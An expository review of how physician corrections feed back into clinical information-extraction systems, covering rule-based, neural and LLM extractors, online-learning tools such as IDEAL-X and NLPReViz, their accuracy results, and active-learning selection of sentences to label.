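# Physician corrections to automated information extraction in clinical decision support

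## How facts are extracted from patient records and where a correction can go

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital patient record. Some of it is structured fields, such as a coded diagnosis with a date, a drug with its dose, or an allergy picked from a list, but most is free text that doctors and nurses type or dictate. Clinical decision support (CDS), the software that gives clinicians alerts, reminders or advice, depends on the structured fields. For example, a warning about a penicillin prescription appears only if someone has entered the allergy where the software looks for it. Such entries are often missing. Jiang-Kells, Brandreth and colleagues (2025) report in *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* that an audit at University College London Hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic found only 62% of inpatients' diagnoses on their problem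 lists, the coded lists of each patient's conditions.

Information extraction software turns the free text in patient records into structured facts. Clinicians who notice mistakes can correct them by accepting, rejecting, editing or adding to the software's output. If these corrections also change the software, the hospital has a feedback loop. Physicians already read the records, so their corrections provide expert labels with little extra work. But a software change that fixes an error in one patient's record can also introduce errors into thousands of others.

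In an invented example, a doctor admits a 45-year-old woman with a chest infection and types "Mother died at 74. Diabetes, stroke." The mother had diabetes, but the extraction software adds it to the patient's problem list. A few weeks later, the decision-support software issues a reminder that the patient's diabetic eye check is overdue. Her physician is puzzled, reads the old note and deletes the diagnosis.

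### Finding, coding and judging a mention

Extraction has three main steps: the software finds a mention of a condition, links it to a code, and judges its context.

A system can find medical terms simply by matching words against a list. *ContextD* (Afzal, Pons and colleagues, 2014) searched Dutch clinical text for exact matches with 153,573 medical terms, a method that misses any misspelt word. MiADE, the London system that Jiang-Kells and colleagues built, uses the open-source program MedCAT. The developers first ran it over 800,000 of the hospital's notes to model statistically which words usually surround each concept, which helps it distinguish between two meanings of one term. It can still mishandle punctuation, and might extract lung cancer from "abnormalities found in lung, cancer not detected". Either method would find the word "diabetes" in the invented note.

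Linking attaches the mention to an entry in a standard vocabulary, so that "diabetes", "diabetes mellitus" and "DM" are all recorded as the same fact. MiADE links to SNOMED CT, an international coded vocabulary of clinical terms. Most of its false suggestions came from acronyms and words with several meanings. For example, a doctor used "analgesia" to mean pain medication, but MedCAT coded it as an inability to feel pain. Large language models (LLMs), which extract or write text in response to written instructions (a prompt), may interpret a passage correctly but return the wrong code. *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026) therefore leaves coding out of its test and covers only whether a note supports a finding.

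The error in the invented record occurs at the third step. Doctors may mention a disease because they have ruled it out, because they suspect it, because the patient had it years ago, or because a relative has it. An extracted concept is of little use until the software has distinguished these cases. *A Case Demonstration of the Open Health Natural Language Processing Toolkit* describes one set of hand-written rules for doing this, the ConText algorithm, as widely adopted. ConText assumes by default that every condition is recent, not negated, and the patient's own. It then searches the sentence for trigger phrases. "No signs of" before a condition or "ruled out" after it marks the condition as negated, and "mother" assigns it to someone else. A trigger normally applies up to the edge of the sentence, though certain words end its effect sooner. A separate list contains phrases like "no change"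 that look like triggers but are not.

This works for "Mother had diabetes." In "Mother died at 74. Diabetes, stroke." the full stop separates the trigger from the disease, so the program assigns the diabetes to the patient by default. Afzal and colleagues, who adapted ConText to Dutch, found errors of this kind in their own results. Their program reached an F-score (a combined accuracy measure, explained below) of 99% to 100% on whose condition it was, but that score understates the problem. At least 98% of the conditions in every type of document belonged to the patient, so a program that always answered "patient" would have scored about the same.

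MiADE replaces the triggers with small neural networks, which label each condition as confirmed, negated or suspected, and as present, historic or irrelevant. The networks have no label for relatives, so the software drops a mother's diabetes only if they label it "irrelevant". Section headings then override the networks, so a condition labelled "irrelevant" under "previous medical history" becomes "historic". Each step adds errors. Jiang-Kells and colleagues found that 83% of the extracted diagnoses were right when they tested only finding and linking, but only 65% were right when the context also had to be correct.

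LLMs read the whole note at once, so a full stop after "74" should affect them less, but they still make the same kinds of error. *Utilizing large language models for detecting hospital-acquired conditions* reports LLMs mistaking past events for current ones and suspected diagnoses for confirmed ones. Jesus, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes*, asked five models whether cardiology patients had a family history of diabetes, hypertension, abnormal blood fats or stroke. The models scored from 0.56 to 0.96, where guessing would score 0.5. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal for identifying family history, which is necessary to read the invented record correctly.

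### Wrong facts and missing facts

Researchers measure extraction against a gold standard, a set of records that people have labelled carefully. Suppose such a set contains 50 true diagnoses. The software extracts 40, of which 32 are right and 8 are wrong, the mother's diabetes among them. Precision is the share of extracted facts that are right, here 32/40 = 0.80. Recall is the share of true facts that the software extracts, here 32/50 = 0.64. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

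F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.64 / 1.44 = 0.71

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so it penalises a system that always answers yes. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) ran 46 models over 380 notes to label 29 conditions. One very small model had a recall of 100% but a precision of 15%, giving it an F1 of 26%.

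A reviewer can find the 8 wrong facts by checking the 40 on the screen, but finding the 18 missing ones means rereading the notes, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary. A physician who only accepts or rejects suggestions, and makes no mistakes, therefore raises precision to 1.00 but leaves recall at 0.64, which limits F1 to 0.78. Developers likewise receive many rejections but few additions. The two kinds of error also affect patients differently, since a false diabetes diagnosis triggers a reminder that may puzzle someone, while a missing penicillin allergy produces no alert.

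Hier and colleagues reviewed findings that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had extracted from 100 neurology notes. The model had quoted its evidence for each finding, so they could check all 83 that the gold standard counted as wrong. They judged that 45 of these were probably valid findings that the human labellers had missed. They did not review the 22 findings that the model had missed, because those had no quotations to check.

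### Four places a correction can go

The physician has deleted diabetes from the woman's problem list. That correction can stay in her record, or it can lead to a change in a dictionary, rule or filter. It can also go into the prompt or examples that an LLM receives, or change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

A correction can be applied to one patient's record alone. It takes effect at once, and the reminders triggered by the wrong diagnosis stop. In MiADE, the clinician chooses before anything enters the record. *Clinical evaluation of MiADE* describes a screen that shows suggested codes beside the note, where the clinician adds the right ones with a few clicks or ignores them. A mistaken correction can do little harm outside that chart, but a physician who deletes a true diagnosis also turns off the reminders that depend on it. The drawback is that the next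 note with the same wording produces the same error, and another physician has to catch it.

Staff can correct a *dictionary, rule or filter* by editing a list, and the change takes effect as soon as the hospital installs it. MiADE, for example, has a filter list of unwanted concepts that staff can amend without retraining anything. An edit affects every later note that matches it, which is useful but risky. Putting diabetes on the filter list would remove the woman's false diagnosis along with every true one in the hospital. A subtler repair would let "mother" apply to the following sentence as well, but then the system would miss the patient's own hypertension in "Mother died at 74. Hypertension since 2019." The repair would have replaced a wrong fact with a missing one, which is harder to notice.

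Afzal and colleagues faced such trade-offs with Dutch notes, where "pa" can mean dad or pathology and "oma" can mean grandmother or a middle-ear infection. These two triggers caused 12 of the 87 false positives they examined. They deliberately left out other triggers, including the Dutch for "is gone", which would have negated too many real conditions. Rules also miss expressions that their writers did not anticipate. In *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, a rule-based system missed "patient needs WIC" as a sign of food insecurity because its word lists did not include WIC, an American nutrition programme, while GPT models recognised it.

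When an LLM extracts the facts, a correction can go into its prompt or the examples it is given. The correction might be a sentence such as "Do not record a relative's disease as the patient's", perhaps with the note about the mother as an example. It then applies to every later note that the hospital processes with that prompt. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, an LLM searched admission notes from the University of Maryland Medical System for patients who lived in long-term care, and it produced 21 false positives. The researchers sorted these by cause (six concerned retirement or independent-living homes), revised the prompt, and tested the new version at Johns Hopkins. There they also found that 35 apparent false positives were the human reviewers' errors, which would have made the prompt worse if they had been used as corrections without being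 checked.

Prompts are easy to write, but their effects are hard to predict. Jesus and colleagues included the Portuguese term for hypertension and its abbreviation in their prompt, yet three of the five models missed the diagnosis in a note that contained both. An instruction can also cause harm even when a model follows it exactly. Hier and colleagues counted it as an error when GPT-5.2 inferred a symptom from a drug, and they propose testing a rule against such inferences. In one of the Brazilian notes, however, a doctor had written that the patient denied diabetes, while the same note documented long-term use of metformin, a diabetes drug, and a blood test consistent with the disease. Jesus and colleagues gave credit to the three models that inferred diabetes from this evidence. A rule against inferring conditions from medication could cause a model to miss that patient's diabetes.

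Changing the model's weights usually takes longest, because one correction is rarely enough. For MiADE, three clinically trained informaticians labelled 400 discharge summaries to train the model, and a further 50 were double-labelled for testing. Online learning, which updates a model after each new example, shortens the wait. A change to the weights reaches every later output, even on notes that look nothing like the corrected ones. To undo it, staff have to restore an earlier version of the model rather than delete a line, so they need a log of what went into each version.

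Training on corrections can also introduce new errors. When the MiADE developers trained the context networks, they replaced the name of each condition with a neutral placeholder, because a network trained mostly on suspected cases of a disease may come to label every case as suspected. Without that precaution, a series of corrections like the physician's could produce a model that attributes every mention of diabetes to a relative. A model can also lose its ability to perform an old task when it is trained on a new one. Holzinger (2016), in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, calls this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, a huge problem for machine learning. A hospital that fine-tunes its model (trains it further) on family histories therefore has to retest it on drugs and allergies too.

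### Interactive machine learning and the case for it in medicine

Holzinger's paper is also a standard argument for involving doctors in training algorithms. It defines interactive machine learning as algorithms that interact with agents, human or computational, and "can optimize their learning behavior through these interactions". In ordinary supervised learning, people label the data beforehand and check the results afterwards, whereas in Holzinger's version the expert intervenes step by step during learning. Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin (2021), in *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning*, distinguish this from the broader term "human-in-the-loop machine learning", which covers human involvement at any stage, including data preparation. Under either definition, a physician whose correction stays in one record is checking the output without training the model.

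The argument for involving doctors in machine learning starts with the small data sets common in medicine, since automatic methods do well with very large ones. Holzinger's example is CADASIL, an inherited disease that causes strokes and affects about 5 people in 100,000, so no single hospital will collect thousands of cases. People can pick up a pattern from a few instances. Doctors in particular often diagnose reliably without being able to state the rules they follow, so a programmer can't write those rules down, but an algorithm might learn them from the doctors' choices. Holzinger traces the approach partly to active learning, in which the model chooses the examples a person should label next and so needs fewer labels.

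Holzinger acknowledged that there was little quantitative evidence for any of this. This is partly because such experiments are hard to repeat, since another laboratory can copy the data and the algorithm but not the doctor.

### What language models change

Holzinger assumed that a machine needs many examples, but LLMs now extract many facts with few or none. Hier and colleagues came close to testing the small-data case directly. They gave GPT-5.2 definitions of 17 neurological findings and no labelled notes, and it reached a precision of 0.734, a recall of 0.921 and an F1 of 0.801, near the level of the human labellers. A smaller clinical language model trained on 80 labelled notes at a time did poorly. If a written definition works better than 80 labelled notes, occasional corrections from physicians seem like a slow way to teach a model what gait impairment or diabetes is.

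Training examples still improve accuracy. On lung pathology reports, *Prompt, Plan, Extract* (2026) found F1 scores of 0.831 to 0.893 for LLMs without training examples, against 0.960 for a trained model. The gap tends to widen as the categories get finer. Dalmia (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*, found that LLMs matched or beat trained models at detecting whether a passage called for any action after discharge, but were worse at sorting the actions into types. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, used a scheme of 113 categories that records, among other things, whether a finding concerns the patient or another person. The best LLM without examples scored an F1 of 0.337. After fine-tuning on 1,672 sentences, all but the smallest of the nine LLMs scored between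 0.882 and 0.914, ahead of the older type of trained model at about 0.84. The study used LLMs that a hospital can run on its own machines, not the strongest available, and part of the gap probably reflects labelling conventions that cannot be inferred without examples.

Corrections may still help clinicians work out what they want extracted. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?*, Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues (2026) describe working for eight months with seven cancer research teams on Libretto, a tool in which clinicians describe what they want from the notes and then approve, reject or comment on what an LLM extracts. Only two of fourteen tasks worked without significant iteration. The LLMs were generally good at interpreting the notes, but the clinicians had requirements they had not stated, such as which notes to trust, what to do when two of them conflict, and whether "recurrence"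 includes a tumour that returns somewhere else in the body. The clinicians often discovered these requirements only when they saw an output they did not want.

A correction of this kind specifies the task and teaches the model little about medicine. A physician who deletes "diabetes" because it was the patient's mother who had it is correcting a misreading, and a better model may make that correction unnecessary. Another physician might delete "diabetes" because the patient had it only during a pregnancy ten years ago. That deletion reflects a view of what belongs on a problem list, and even a model that reads records more accurately won't apply that criterion unless somebody states it.

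## Early systems that retrain while physicians review reports

Before LLMs, extraction software had to learn what belongs on a problem list from labelled examples rather than from a physician's instructions. Experts took a long time to produce these examples. Between 2016 and 2019, several research groups tried to collect labels from people who were already reading the reports, and to retrain the software while they read. The models are now dated, but their designers had to make choices that any feedback loop requires, such as how to treat output that a physician leaves unchanged.

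### IDEAL-X

IDEAL-X is a program that copies facts from medical reports into a table. Zheng, Lu and colleagues built it at Emory University in Atlanta and tested it on the reports of heart patients in a research biobank (*Effective Information Extraction Framework for Heterogeneous Clinical Reports Using Online Machine Learning*, 2017).

The user sees a report on the left of the screen and a form on the right. The user chooses the form's fields, such as "heart rate" or "diseases", and can set limits on them (a heart rate has to be a number from 0 to 200). The program needs no training beforehand, so it leaves the form blank for the first report. The user highlights a value in the text and clicks the field where it belongs. With later reports, the program fills in what it can, and the user fixes the mistakes.

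Suppose the first report contains the sentence "The patient reports history of diabetes and hypertension", and the user enters both diseases. IDEAL-X stores the two answers together with the words around them ("patient", "report", "history"), their position in the document, their part of speech, and features of their spelling such as capital letters. It then processes the next report in five steps:

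1. It looks for sentences that probably contain a disease, either because they resemble earlier sentences with answers in them or because they include a known disease name.
2. It picks out candidate words in those sentences. A hidden Markov model, which is a statistical model of sequences, estimates which words are answers and which merely surround them.
3. It filters the candidates. Some filters come from past answers: if the accepted values have nearly all been nouns, for example, the program can drop a verb. Other filters remove conditions that the note negates and treatments that are only planned.
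4. It scores the remaining candidates. A field such as heart rate gets the best one, while a field such as medications gets every candidate above a threshold.
5. It converts the answers to standard terms and merges those from all of the patient's reports into one row.

Corrections take effect when the user moves to the next report. IDEAL-X then compares the values it filled in with the values now in the form. Values that the user entered or left alone become positive examples, and the program's values that the user changed become negative ones. The program uses the positive examples to update its list of words that tend to appear near an answer. It also recalculates the probabilities in the hidden Markov model and checks whether any new filter fits enough examples to take effect.

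Updates like these are quick because such models rest largely on counts. One of the probabilities in a hidden Markov model of this kind is, in essence:

P(answer follows context word) = times an answer has followed a context word / times any word has followed a context word

If the reports so far give 30/200 = 0.150, and the next report adds 2 answers in 10 such positions, the new value is 32/210 = 0.152. The program does not have to reprocess the old reports. A single correction has less effect as the counts grow. This limits the damage from a careless click, but an error learned from many examples also takes many corrections to undo.

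Each field has its own models, so a correction under "diseases" doesn't affect "medications". The rules for negation and for uncertain or planned events are built in, so users can't fix errors in those rules by correcting the output. The mother's diabetes in the invented record would also be difficult. If the physician deleted it, the program would store a negative example, but the filters that learn from negative examples use part of speech, range of values and spelling, and the mother's diabetes looks the same as anyone else's on all three. A separate "family history" section in the report would give the program more information to use, since it also records where in a document the answers occur.

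The X in the name stands for an optional controlled vocabulary, which users can write themselves. It lists terms and their variants, and it can group drugs, so that pindolol counts as a beta blocker. Users can also ask for inferences from drugs, for instance that a patient on metformin has diabetes. Hier and colleagues counted such inferences as errors. The vocabulary can also include context rules that make the program skip drug names under the heading "Allergies", or ignore "statin" when the next word is "intolerant".

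### What online learning added

Zheng and colleagues randomly selected 100 of about 5,000 patients in the biobank and grouped their reports by style. The 100 reports on cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart, were semi-structured, with many values already next to a label. The 100 reports on coronary angiography, X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries, used standard sentence patterns. Another 315 documents, including discharge summaries and clinic letters, were free narrative.

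Two people, who were physicians, trainees or students whom the biobank had trained, labelled every record independently. A cardiovascular researcher then settled any disagreement between their labels and the program's output. This probably removed some human errors, but it slightly favours the program, because a mistake shared by the program and the labellers would not have been reviewed.

The program began the catheterisation and angiography reports with no training or vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues scored its answers to each report before the user corrected them, so it was always tested on a report it had not seen, and the blank forms at the start lowered its score. They compared three arrangements on the narrative reports.

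| Reports | What the program had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catheterisation | Online learning only | 99.8% | 96.5% | 98.1% |
| Angiography | Online learning only | 97.2% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Narrative | List of terms only | 80.9% | 99.4% | 89.2% |
| Narrative | List of terms, and online learning on the first 10 patients | 94.9% | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| Narrative | List of terms, and context rules written by physicians | 96.5% | 99.4% | 97.9% |

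The benefit of the corrections is clearest in the narrative reports, which contained 855 true values. With the list of terms alone, precision was 80.9%, which works out to about 200 wrong extractions. After a user corrected the 38 reports of the first ten patients, that number fell to about 46. Physicians who wrote context rules by hand first studied the reports of another 100 patients, and their rules did only slightly better. For a research team without a programmer, correcting 38 reports is an attractive alternative to writing rules.

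Recall stayed at 99.4% throughout because the list of terms already found almost everything, so the corrections only had to teach the program which mentions to ignore. Physicians can write a nearly complete list for this task because it covered just 15 disease fields and 10 medication fields in cardiology. Zheng and colleagues did not try online learning without a list on the narrative reports, and they describe high accuracy without a vocabulary as an unsolved problem. The high scores for online learning alone therefore apply to fairly regular reports.

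### NLPReViz: correcting a whole collection

IDEAL-X processes reports one at a time. NLPReViz, from the University of Pittsburgh, lets a physician see and correct the software's answers to yes-or-no questions across a whole collection. *An Interactive Tool for Natural Language Processing on Clinical Text* (Trivedi, Hwa and colleagues, 2017) applies it to colonoscopy reports, which researchers use to measure how well doctors perform the procedure. One question was whether the report discussed a biopsy.

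The main screen is a grid, with a row for each patient's documents and a column for each of 14 questions. A cell contains "true", "false" or a question mark, and a darker colour indicates a more confident prediction. Clicking a cell opens the full report, where the tool highlights the words that count most towards either answer.

Behind each column is a support vector machine, a type of model that in its simplest form gives every word a weight and adds the weights up:

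score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + ...

Here each x indicates whether a word occurs in the report, each w is the weight learned for that word, and b is a constant. The model predicts "true" when the score is above zero. It ignores word order, so it treats "no" and "biopsy" as separate clues even when they are adjacent.

Physicians could correct the model in three ways. They could change the answer for one report. They could highlight the words that justified an answer, which gives the model more information than the answer alone because most of the hundreds of words in a report have nothing to do with biopsies. Or they could search for a word, explore a "word tree" (a diagram of all the phrases that contain it), and label all the reports containing a certain phrase at once. Labeling by phrase is fast, but it works only if the phrase means the same thing in every report. Physicians who tried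 it worried about making mistakes when they could not see the whole report.

The corrections waited in a list until the physician pressed a button to retrain. The tool marked contradictory items in red and corrections that would reverse earlier ones in yellow. After retraining, the grid showed every changed answer in bold, so the physician could see at once if correcting one report had the side effect of changing forty others.

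Trivedi, Hwa and their colleagues first watched four clinicians, and a fifth in a pilot session, think aloud as they used the tool. All were also researchers and knew colonoscopy well. They worked with 280 documents and a model initially trained on 30 labelled ones. The physicians were used to thinking in rules, and were unsure what to do with a phrase that indicated a biopsy in most reports but not all. They wanted to mark words as irrelevant, but the tool did not allow it. They also did not know how often to retrain. The grid could show them that an answer had changed, but they had to judge whether the model had improved overall. One suggestion was to let users test their model against a set of hand-labelled reports.

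*NLPReViz* (Trivedi, Pham and colleagues, 2018) reports a later, larger experiment in which nine physicians built and revised models for two questions. One question was about biopsies and the other was about the appendiceal orifice, the opening of the appendix, which a doctor sees on reaching the far end of the colon. Training began with as few as 10 documents. For the appendiceal orifice, the final F1 was between 0.78 and 0.91, an improvement of 13.26% to 29.90%. For biopsies, it was between 0.88 and 0.94, but the change ranged from −1.52% to 11.74%, so at least one model got slightly worse after a physician reviewed its output.

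A drop of 1.52% is small and may be chance. Biopsy was probably the easier question, because the word itself often indicates the answer, and a misleading correction can do more harm to a model that is already good. Still, the drop means that expert feedback can't be assumed to help, even when it comes from an attentive physician who agreed to take part in a study.

### Incidental findings in radiology reports

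The Pittsburgh group's next tool, described in *Interactive NLP in Clinical Care* (Trivedi, Dadashzadeh and colleagues, 2019), was closer to everyday clinical work. It was built to identify incidental findings in trauma patients' radiology reports. Scans of injured patients often show something unrelated to the injury, from a harmless kidney cyst to a dangerous lung nodule. Doctors at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center read the reports every day and list these findings in a handover note.

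The tool shows all of a patient's radiology reports on one page and highlights in yellow the sentences that it predicts contain an incidental finding. The physician can right-click to remove a wrong highlight, add a missing one or confirm a correct one. The tool retrains its model when the physician opens the next patient's reports, with no noticeable delay. It again uses support vector machines that ignore word order, with separate ones for whole reports, sections and sentences. When a physician marks text as a finding, the tool also creates similar artificial text as extra training data.

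Whether a finding is incidental depends on the clinical context, since a mass that is unexpected in a trauma patient may be the reason a cancer patient is in hospital. Two trauma physicians created the gold standard using a list of definitions, which included any solid lung lesion and any abdominal aortic aneurysm of at least 4 cm. Their agreement on a first batch, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.73. It rose to 0.83 after they discussed their differences and revised the guidelines.

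Fifteen physicians, nine of them residents, then used the tool for an hour each by web conference. Everyone started with the same model, which the researchers had trained on the reports of six patients. The tool showed highlights in every other case, and in the rest the physicians had to find everything themselves. They reviewed 29 cases on average.

Trivedi and colleagues tested the models on reports that the physicians had not reviewed. For identifying reports with a finding, the average F1 started at 0.31 and ended at 0.75. The score for sections went up from 0.32 to 0.68, and the score for single sentences from 0.22 to 0.60. The gain came entirely from recall. For whole reports, recall rose from 0.19 to 0.72 while precision fell from 0.90 to 0.77. For every 100 reports with a finding, the original model caught 19 and raised about 2 false alarms, while the average final model caught 72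 and raised about 20.

The opposite happened with IDEAL-X on narrative reports, where corrections improved precision and left recall unchanged. Much of the difference comes from the starting points. IDEAL-X had a list of terms that found nearly everything, so users mainly removed false extractions. The Pittsburgh model had been trained on only six patients and missed most findings, which physicians then had to add. They did so because the study required them to find every incidental finding, which meant reading the reports in full. Physicians rarely add findings in ordinary use, so recall would probably rise less.

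The physicians spent an average of 134 seconds on a case with highlights and 148 seconds on one without, a statistically significant saving of about 9%. They also averaged 42 clicks and other feedback actions with highlights, against 55 without. The models' final F1 and the agreement of the physicians' labels with the gold standard did not differ significantly between the two conditions. Correcting the software's suggestions thus produced training data about as good as labelling from scratch, and slightly faster. On the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100 on which 68 is average, the tool scored 78.67, compared with 70.56 for the earlier NLPReViz.

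The 14-second saving was modest, but physicians could hardly have saved much more time without missing findings. The average final model found only 48% of the sentences that contained an incidental finding, so a physician who skipped the unhighlighted text would have missed about half of them. One participant liked the highlighting but worried about overlooking things that the tool had not marked.

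Another problem is that when a physician reads a report and changes nothing, the tool assumes its predictions were correct and learns from them. IDEAL-X does the same with values that the user leaves alone. This saves a lot of clicking, and it was reasonable in the experiment, where the physicians were there to look for incidental findings and had little else to do. On a ward, a doctor may leave a prediction alone because it is right, because the error did not seem worth correcting, or because they were interrupted. The tool would treat all three as approval, so if it missed a lung nodule and a hurried doctor did not correct it, the model could learn that the sentence describing the nodule contained nothing of interest.

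### Simulated and real annotators

Yimam, Biemann and colleagues, including Holzinger, had tried a similar loop a little earlier, on published medical research instead of patient records. In *An adaptive annotation approach for biomedical entity and relation recognition* (2016), they used WebAnno, a general tool for labelling text. The annotator works in the upper half of the screen, and the model's suggestions appear in the lower half. Clicking a correct suggestion copies it to the upper half.

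Yimam and colleagues produced their learning curve without annotators, by releasing an already labelled data set to the model in growing portions to simulate step-by-step labelling. The model reached an F-score of 32% with 40 sentences, 54% with 600, and 69% with all 18,555. The first 600 sentences therefore raised the score more than the remaining 18,000 or so, which supports the idea that a small amount of labelling is enough to start producing suggestions. But a simulated annotator always gives the gold-standard answer, never gets tired, and is never swayed by a suggestion on the screen. And at 54%, nearly half of the suggestions were wrong, which may be tolerable for someone labelling a data set but would be far too many for decision support.

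The work with medical professionals was much smaller. They labelled abstracts on the causes of a type of leukaemia, using categories chosen for that research. After five abstracts (86 sentences), the tool began to offer useful suggestions, and after nine more, the suggestions were better and more numerous. The annotators felt that they were working faster, though this was not a timed result.

In another test, a medical expert corrected the model's suggestions on 20 documents that already had published labels. For proteins, the expert's labels matched the published ones better than the model's did, with an F-score of 65% against 54%. For a vaguer category called "entity", the expert scored 26% and the model 55%. Yimam and colleagues attribute the expert's lower score to the category being too coarse for her purposes. She also added a category for cells and seven new types of relation, such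 as that between an antibody and its antigen, because the published scheme did not cover what she wanted to study.

So an expert can look worse than the software when the gold standard was made for someone else's purpose. Similarly, if hospital developers check a physician's corrections against labels that a research team made for a different project, they may throw out corrections that are sensible for patient care.

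Yimam and colleagues also had the software suggest relations by copying. Once the expert had linked two terms, the software proposed the same link wherever both appeared again. This produced about 20 suggestions on average within a document, but only 0.18 across documents. They concluded that copying was not enough and that relations needed a proper learning algorithm.

### How far the results carry

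Holzinger had complained of a lack of quantitative evidence for interactive machine learning, and these studies supplied some. They provide good evidence that people who know medicine but not machine learning can train a narrow extraction model in about an hour, if the question is well defined and the reports resemble one another. It is less clear that these results depend on retraining the model during review. Zheng and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained in a single pass on the same 38 reports, labeled in advance, which might have done just as well. The Pittsburgh radiology experiment came closest to such a comparison, and there the highlights saved time without producing a better model.

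The small number of users is another weakness. Nine physicians tested NLPReViz for accuracy and fifteen tested the radiology tool, all in research sessions with a single task. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the radiology task was somewhat artificial, because doctors normally read a patient's notes for several purposes at once rather than searching dozens of patients' notes in a row for one thing.

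In the radiology study, each physician trained a separate model. All fifteen models started from the same point, but their final F1 scores for sentences ranged from 0.50 to 0.68. A hospital would have to choose between giving doctors personal models, some much worse than others, and combining everyone's corrections into a shared one. A shared model would learn faster, but it would receive contradictory corrections from doctors who disagree about what counts as a finding. The Pittsburgh group left models for whole teams to future work.

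None of these experiments changed a live patient's record or triggered an alert. Wrong extractions only lowered a score, so the studies cannot show whether the remaining errors would have been safe in decision support. Even with an F1 of 97%, there were roughly 46 wrong diagnoses and medications for 100 patients.

### Later use

The Pittsburgh tools seem to have remained research software. The group released the code for NLPReViz, and Trivedi (2019) still calls both tools prototypes in a doctoral dissertation that covers them, *Interactive Natural Language Processing for Clinical Text*. A related program, RapTAT, used online learning to pre-label clinical notes for human annotators. According to *Assisted annotation of biomedical text using rapTAT, an online learning-based tool*, RapTAT was meant to reduce the cost of producing the labelled documents that other systems need for training and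 testing.

Such tools did not end copying by hand. *EndoExtract* (2026) describes research assistants who still read ultrasound reports on endometriosis in one window and type the values into a spreadsheet in another. Opening each source document takes them four or five steps. Their trust in automatic extraction depended on the type of field and was high for objective fields. If people check trusted fields less closely, an unchanged value in those fields is weaker evidence that the value is correct.

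IDEAL-X found further use in research and disease surveillance. Zheng, Jabbour and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Information Extraction on Treatment and Prognosis*, applied it to 261 documents from 50 lung cancer patients who had received radiotherapy and chemotherapy. The program learned to extract treatment details, such as dates and radiation doses, from corrections. For side effects, they turned learning off and used a dictionary of 28 terms, which gave a precision of 95.7% and a recall of 94.5%. A short list may be enough when the possible answers are known in advance. Recall was lower for the learned fields, partly because the score included early documents processed while the program was still learning. The program also failed when the answer required reasoning, for instance when a note mentioned four cycles of chemotherapy before radiation without using any of the usual terms for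 chemotherapy given first.

Wendelboe, Saber and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test in *Exploring the Applicability of Using Natural Language Processing*, which aimed to count blood clots in the veins and lungs for public health surveillance. They took an IDEAL-X model that researchers at Emory had trained on an orthopaedic hospital's reports, and ran it on 3,078 imaging reports from Duke University and the University of Oklahoma. They did not retrain it, because they wanted to know how well it would work on reports from other institutions. The model found 96.3% of the clots, and 89.1% of the reports it flagged were true cases. It correctly cleared 92% of the reports without a clot, compared with at least 99.3% at the original hospital.

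Many of the new errors had obvious causes. Duke's reports included ventilation-perfusion scans, which compare air flow and blood flow in the lungs and were absent from the model's training data. The model wrongly reported a clot in 38 of the 48 negative scans. In Oklahoma, 25 of the 43 false positives were clots in superficial veins, which the surveillance programme did not count. IDEAL-X was designed to learn from errors like these, and a user at Duke might have removed most of the errors there by correcting its output for a few dozen scans. But Duke would then have had a different model from Oklahoma, and a change in its count of blood clots could have come from the patients or from the software. The program was also not connected to either hospital's record system, so staff had to collect the reports for it by hand.

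## Choosing which sentences a clinician should label

IDEAL-X and the Pittsburgh tools learned from whichever report the user opened next. Clinical notes are repetitive, so much of that labelling adds little to a model. Once a model has been trained on forty prescriptions written like "Metformin 500 mg", the forty-first adds almost nothing. Active learning is meant to avoid this waste. The software starts with a large pool of unlabelled sentences and a model trained on a handful of labelled ones. It uses the model to rank the pool, a person labels the top sentences, and the software retrains the model on them. It then ranks the remaining sentences, and the cycle repeats until time or money runs out.

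Most evidence for active learning comes from simulated annotators like the one Yimam and colleagues used. Simulations can show that a model needs fewer labelled sentences, but not that a clinician spends less time labelling, because no person does the labelling.

### Least confidence

The usual way to rank the pool is uncertainty sampling, which puts the sentences that the model is least sure about first. The clinical studies mostly used a model called a conditional random field (CRF), which labels every word as the beginning of a medical concept, the inside of one, or outside any concept. In "chest infection today", the correct labels are beginning, inside, outside. A CRF gives a score to every possible way of labelling the sentence and converts the scores into probabilities:

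P(y | x) = exp(score of y) / sum of exp(score) over all possible labellings of x

Here x is the sentence and y is one way of labelling it. If y* is the most probable labelling, the least-confidence rule defines the sentence's uncertainty as

u(x) = 1 − P(y* | x)

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.92 to its best labelling of "Patient started metformin" and 0.35 to its best labelling of "Pt c/o SOB, r/o PE" (the patient complains of shortness of breath, rule out a clot in the lung). Subtracting each probability from 1 gives uncertainties of 0.08 and 0.65, so the clinician sees the second sentence first.

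The rule also tends to favour long sentences, because the probability is for the whole sentence and every extra word is another chance of a mistake. If a model's confidence in each word were 95%, and the words were independent, its confidence in an 11-word sentence would be 0.95¹¹ = 0.57, and in a 27-word sentence 0.95²⁷ = 0.25. The longer sentence looks much more uncertain, although the confidence per word is the same. *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop* (Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok, 2012), a report from the American research organisation MITRE, found a bias towards long sentences in all but one of the selection rules it plotted.

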